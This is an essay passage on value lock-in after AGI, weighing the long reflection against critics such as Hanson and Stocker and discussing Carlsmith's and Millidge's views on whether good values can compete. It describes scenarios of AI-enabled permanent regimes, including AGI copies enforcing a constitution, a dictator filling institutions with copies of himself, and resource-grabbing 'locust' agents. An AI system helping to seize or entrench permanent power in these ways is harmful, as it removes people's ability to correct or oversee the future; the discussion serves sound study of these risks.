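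Sharing power isn't enough if a majority can forbid whatever it dislikes. A majority might ban some kinds of digital mind that it cares little about, even if a minority valued them above everything else. To prevent this, each group needs some resources that the others can't vote away, and considerable freedom in how it uses them. But that freedom must have limits, or it would also protect Alice while she prepares to mistreat her animals.

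People also have to decide when to bargain. Forethought notes that someone who isn't yet rich may care mostly about things he could soon have enough of, such as a comfortable home and good health. Altruists could probably buy his claim to a distant galaxy cheaply. Once he has everything he needs, he may want the galaxy and ask far more for it. So altruists do better by bargaining early, but neither side will have had much time to reflect, so he may sell something he would later have treasured, and they may buy it for a purpose they would later reject.

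## Is it enough to avoid fixing values too early?

People who bargain too early can correct their mistakes only if they can renegotiate. The argument that reflection leads to good values assumes that nothing makes such mistakes permanent before people have had time to think. Some optimists believe this is the only condition reflection needs to produce good values. But it may be hard to keep mistakes from becoming permanent, and the future can still go badly even if none do.

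### How values could become permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the future becomes locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. Ord's definition in *The Precipice* (2020) is that key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. This may leave out a dictator who could reform his regime whenever he liked but never will, whereas the definition based on uncertainty includes him. The uncertainty definition also includes a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, so lock-in in this sense isn't always bad.

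Some regimes that were meant to last ended quickly, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after 12 years. Regimes have fallen because foreigners invaded, rulers died, soldiers rebelled or new technology changed what people believed. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could remove all of these causes.

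Suppose a government dominates the world and wants to preserve its constitution forever. It could train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, put it in charge of the army and police, and store copies of the original AGI in many places. From time to time, it could load one and ask whether the current enforcers are still faithful to the constitution. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) compares this to the Supreme Court being able to consult the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton.

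Copying errors would be a minor problem. If each stored copy of some instruction has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and the government goes by the majority of three copies, the chance of an error is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

With five copies, the chance is about 1 in 100,000. Copies protect values from accidents, but an AI system might also change its values as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the government could regularly reset its AI systems, have many of them vote on hard cases, or keep them away from ideas that might change their values, in the extreme case by forbidding philosophy.

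They acknowledge that if some form of moral realism is true, all institutions that take philosophy seriously might end up behaving in much the same way. Only institutions that refused to investigate certain questions could then keep their original values. So even if reflection reliably improved values, a ruler who foresaw this could protect his bad values by banning reflection.

Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate. They are less sure about trillions of years, and they mostly don't discuss how likely anyone is to try to bring about such stability.

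A ruler who wanted to try would have several new ways to keep power. Forethought imagines Stalin making an AI system that closely imitated him and filling the Politburo, army and police with copies of it. A ruler could also design his subjects to admire him, and would then hardly need police. According to *What is lock-in*, Ord uses the term "desired dystopia" for a world that people want even though it falls far short of what they could have had. Ending old age might make less difference by itself. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if he didn't age.

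Values could also become permanent without a dictator. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first may keep them indefinitely. Forethought estimates that the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. One generation could therefore divide up the stars before anyone had thought much about what to do with them.

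Finally, individuals might edit their own minds. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would ever shake it. Someone else might make herself want to obey her favourite teacher, and want to go on wanting it. People might do this to prove their loyalty to a party or a cause, and their friends might expect it of them.

None of these arrangements has to be permanent from the start. Forethought describes a world government that can secure its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those to secure the next 40. It calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose that the government has a 10% chance of falling in the first stage, and that the risk halves at every stage after that. The chance that it never falls is

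0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81.

If the risk instead stayed at 10% per stage, the government would have only a 35% chance of surviving the first ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and would eventually fall. The decisive moment could therefore come while the regime still looks temporary. Forethought thinks someone might already be able to start such a process.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed that humanity first reduce the risk of existential catastrophe (extinction or anything else that permanently destroys humanity's potential) to almost nothing. Then, in a period they call the long reflection, people would put off irreversible choices, such as settling other stars, while they worked out what is valuable.

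In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord said that existential catastrophes need special care because people usually learn by trial and error, and after an existential catastrophe there is no next time. He counts "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime enslaves everyone, as one of these catastrophes, so making humanity safe in his sense already includes preventing the worst kinds of lock-in.

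Proposals differ widely about how long the reflection should last. EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from a research agenda by the philosopher Hilary Greaves and others, thousands or millions of years from Wei Dai, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill imagines 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. He thinks this would sacrifice very little compared with what is at stake. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years of it is proportionally the same as seven hours of an 80-year human life.

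During this time, people would commit only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as greater knowledge and empathy. AI systems could offer arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, but people would make the judgements, at least at first. MacAskill is sympathetic to moral realism, but he thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to find out what is right and do it.

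#### Could people stop irreversible change?

The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in 2021. He argued that many people's small choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that are extremely expensive to reverse. Millions of people decided to buy cars, for example, and the resulting cities would be too expensive to rebuild. In his view, preventing all such change for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war. He also argued that people would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal, and that if ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could make it last forever.

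Defenders of the long reflection could reply that it would allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only changes that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson answers that almost anything short of extinction is reversible if people are willing to give up enough to reverse it. Someone would then have to decide how much is too much to give up. Defenders also point out that humans have lived through very long periods with little technological change, so they can evidently tolerate it. But those people didn't have to turn down technologies that could have made them rich.

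Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could even begin the long reflection. To eliminate the risk of nuclear war, people might need a world government, or a single country with all the nuclear weapons, but that is the sort of choice they were supposed to postpone until they had reflected. They would face the same problem if they had to enhance their own minds to reflect well.

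Stocker also doubts that people could keep it up. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and people would be making sacrifices for others more distant from them in time than the builders of the pyramids are from us. If the first group to explore the galaxy stood to gain a great deal, every group would have a reason to break the agreement before another did. Stocker thinks only authoritarian governments could stop them.

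Stocker thinks the best counter-argument is that the reflection might be short. By one estimate, all the humans who have ever lived have performed about 10³⁶ mental operations, while a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² every second. In principle, it could repeat all human thinking a million times a second. People would be much more willing to wait if the pause lasted only a few days. But they would still have to get safely through the years before they could build the computer. Stocker also doubts that philosophy is mostly computation, since great philosophers have often responded to the particular problems of their time.

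#### Would people think well during a pause?

Another objection is that halting material progress would make people worse at moral thinking. Engineers and merchants often learn quickly that they are wrong, because the bridge falls down or the customers leave, but people can argue badly about the good life for decades. A society without war, growth or exploration would lose some of the pressure to think clearly, and beliefs could spread because they were enjoyable or because people punished anyone who doubted them. Without growth, people would also gain mainly at others' expense, so they would have more reason to use moral arguments against each other.

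This is a strong objection to a complete halt, but the long reflection may not require one. Engineers could keep working on Earth while nobody settled the stars. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill also wanted societies to try different ways of living and people to move fairly freely between them, which would give some evidence about which societies are better. That evidence would be imperfect, because a society can be pleasant to live in because it takes what it needs from its neighbours.

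The researcher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, objects to how the idea is often used to persuade people who mainly want to prevent suffering that they should make sure humanity survives. They are told that our descendants can reflect and then decide whether settling space would be a mistake. Gloor replies that careful, compassionate descendants would avoid most bad futures anyway, and that he worries about the futures in which such people never get control.

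### How long would it be worth waiting?

Even if people could pause, something might go wrong while they waited. Suppose that people who act now have a 60% chance of choosing the right future, and that reflection would raise this to 80%. Suppose also that each century of waiting carries a 1% chance of losing everything. If they wait n centuries, the chance that they survive and then choose correctly is

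0.8 × 0.99ⁿ.

This is more than 0.6 only while n is below ln(0.75)/ln(0.99), or about 28.6, so the longest wait worth accepting is 28 centuries. A shorter wait is better if it is enough to get the full benefit of reflection. If five centuries were enough, people should stop then, with a 76% chance of success. After 28 centuries, their chance would be only slightly above the 60% they started with.

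How long it is worth waiting before fixing values depends heavily on the risk of existential catastrophe. Ord puts that risk at about one in six for this century. At that rate, waiting would be worthwhile for only one century. At 0.1% per century, it would be worthwhile for 287 centuries. Reflecting for a million years would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about 1 in 35,000 per century.

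These numbers support Ord and MacAskill's view that people should make themselves safe before they reflect at length. They also strengthen Stocker's objection, because if only irreversible decisions can reduce the risk that far, people will have to make those decisions with very little reflection. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues against giving overwhelming priority to reducing existential risk, partly because values, institutions and the distribution of power can also become locked in.

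The calculation assumes that reflection helps. If people's values were likely to get worse during the wait, even one century would be too long.

### What could go wrong if nothing is fixed?

Even if humanity survives and nobody locks in any values, some values will gain power at the expense of others, and they may not be the ones anybody would choose on reflection.

In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that humans will eventually be unable to compete with AI systems as workers. Human values could still compete, because others can do the work of acting on them, as when a mother hires a security guard to protect her children. Carlsmith was more concerned about whether good values could compete with other values when both sides had equally capable AI systems working for them.

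One reason for optimism is what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. If a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser compete for galaxies, the utilitarian can copy everything her rival does to acquire them. She only needs to behave differently at the end, when she fills her galaxies with happy beings instead of paperclips. They might waste resources on an arms race, but both would prefer to avoid one, so they have a reason to make an agreement.

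Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent that only wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, which he compares to a locust. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The utilitarian can't copy this strategy without destroying what she wanted the galaxy for. She can't negotiate an end to the waste either, because the locusts want the waste. If locusts begin with 1% of all resources, and the ratio of their resources to everyone else's rises by 1% each century, they will own half of everything after about 46,000 years, long before a million-year reflection is over.

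Good agents may have other handicaps, such as refusing to lie or to exploit anyone. Less cautious agents may also take galaxies while others are still reflecting on what to do with them. In that case, competition selects against reflection, which is supposed to improve people's values.

The danger is smaller if defence is easier than attack in space, because locusts then can't take what others already hold. A commenter on the talk thought this about 80% likely, and so put the expected loss from leaving locusts alone at roughly 20%. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims about wars in space. He thinks a world of locusts might not be worthless, since they would need to be intelligent to build spaceships, and they might be conscious if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence. But he concludes that the best futures probably require people to restrain such agents, and how much control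 this might take frightens him.

#### When competition favours kindness

The AI researcher Beren Millidge was more hopeful in a talk in December 2025, because he thinks competition produced human values. Groups whose members help each other tend to beat less cooperative groups, so evolution favoured affection, friendship and the anger that leads people to punish cheats. Competition doesn't always produce a single winner, either. Many species of plankton coexist despite competing fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. When one species becomes very common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses.

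Millidge expects competition to favour recognisable values only under certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, so that they can unite against a bully. They have to gain from cooperation, communicate well and remember who has cheated them. Their computing power must also be limited, because if an agent could always calculate exactly when it would gain from theft, it would have no use for a general rule against stealing.

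A standard game shows why memory and repeated dealings matter. Suppose two agents each earn 3 points per round when they cooperate. An agent that cheats earns 5 points in that round, but its partner never trusts it again, and it earns 1 point in every later round. If d is the chance of another round after each one, cooperating is worth

3 / (1 − d)

and cheating is worth 5 + d / (1 − d). Cheating therefore pays whenever d is below 0.5. An agent that can cheat and then leave for another star has little reason to be honest.

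Advanced AI systems might not meet Millidge's conditions. One system could become more powerful than all the rest together, or several could merge instead of learning to trust one another. Commenters on the talk also doubted that AI systems that were friendly to one another would be friendly to humans. One pointed out that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world with only companies in it would be dead. Humans with nothing to trade and no way to punish cheating would gain little from cooperation among AI systems.

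#### Contagious ideas and drifting values

Ideas compete too, and one can spread because it is flattering or easy to remember. Suppose that every decade 10% of the people who hold a well-supported moral view switch to a catchier one, and 5% of those who hold the catchier view switch back. Eventually, about two-thirds of people will hold the catchier view, however few held it at first, even though nobody has locked anything in and everyone remains free to change their mind.

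Carlsmith lists several ways that good values could lose, including differences in persuasiveness. AI systems that argue better than champion debaters could enlarge these differences, especially if the people who run them care more about winning converts than about being right.

Values may also drift without competition, as they do in the random-walk model. Millidge notes that this drift would be hard to prevent across large distances. A probe in a galaxy billions of light-years away could exchange only a few messages with its makers over billions of years, and would mostly have to decide for itself. Its makers could try to design it to keep its values fixed, but this would be a form of lock-in. It would also take resources, while agents who don't care what their successors value could use the same amount to expand.

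### Which rules should people fix?

Keeping the future open therefore takes continual effort. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that somebody establishes a permanent regime, the chance that nobody does so for 10,000 years is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005,

or about 1 in 22,000. To do much better, people would need institutions that reliably stop anyone from seizing permanent power, and those institutions would have to be very hard to overthrow. This is a puzzle for anyone who wants to avoid fixing things too early, because they would have to fix some rules to protect everything else.

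One answer is to fix how people make changes without fixing what they decide. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all changes except those made through a few processes people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) has a similar aim. It uses "viatopia" to mean a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one proposal for what such a society would look like. Forethought's provisional list of useful features includes a low risk of catastrophe, many open options, debates in which better arguments win over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

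But rules about procedure can contain moral mistakes too. MacAskill points out that Aristotle was brilliant and cared deeply about ethics, yet defended slavery. If Aristotle had written a permanent constitution to protect free debate among citizens, it would probably have excluded slaves from the debate. People writing such rules today would have to decide whether digital minds may vote, and they could be just as wrong.

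They could make the rules easier to change, but then the rules would give less protection. If 51% of people can abolish them, one catchy idea may be enough to end the arrangement. If abolishing them takes 90%, slightly more than a tenth of the population can keep them in place forever, as Hanson feared. A compromise would be to require large majorities only for steps that nobody can undo. A simple majority could then reform the schools or the courts, while settling another galaxy would need much wider agreement. Like Yudkowsky's procedure, this would favour people who want to leave the galaxies alone, but later generations could still choose differently.

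Some choices are hard to classify as private or public. Someone who edits out her ability to doubt her religion changes only her own mind, and a rule against this would restrict a very personal freedom. Without such a rule, however, people who made this edit would never change back, and if they also lived forever, their numbers could only grow.
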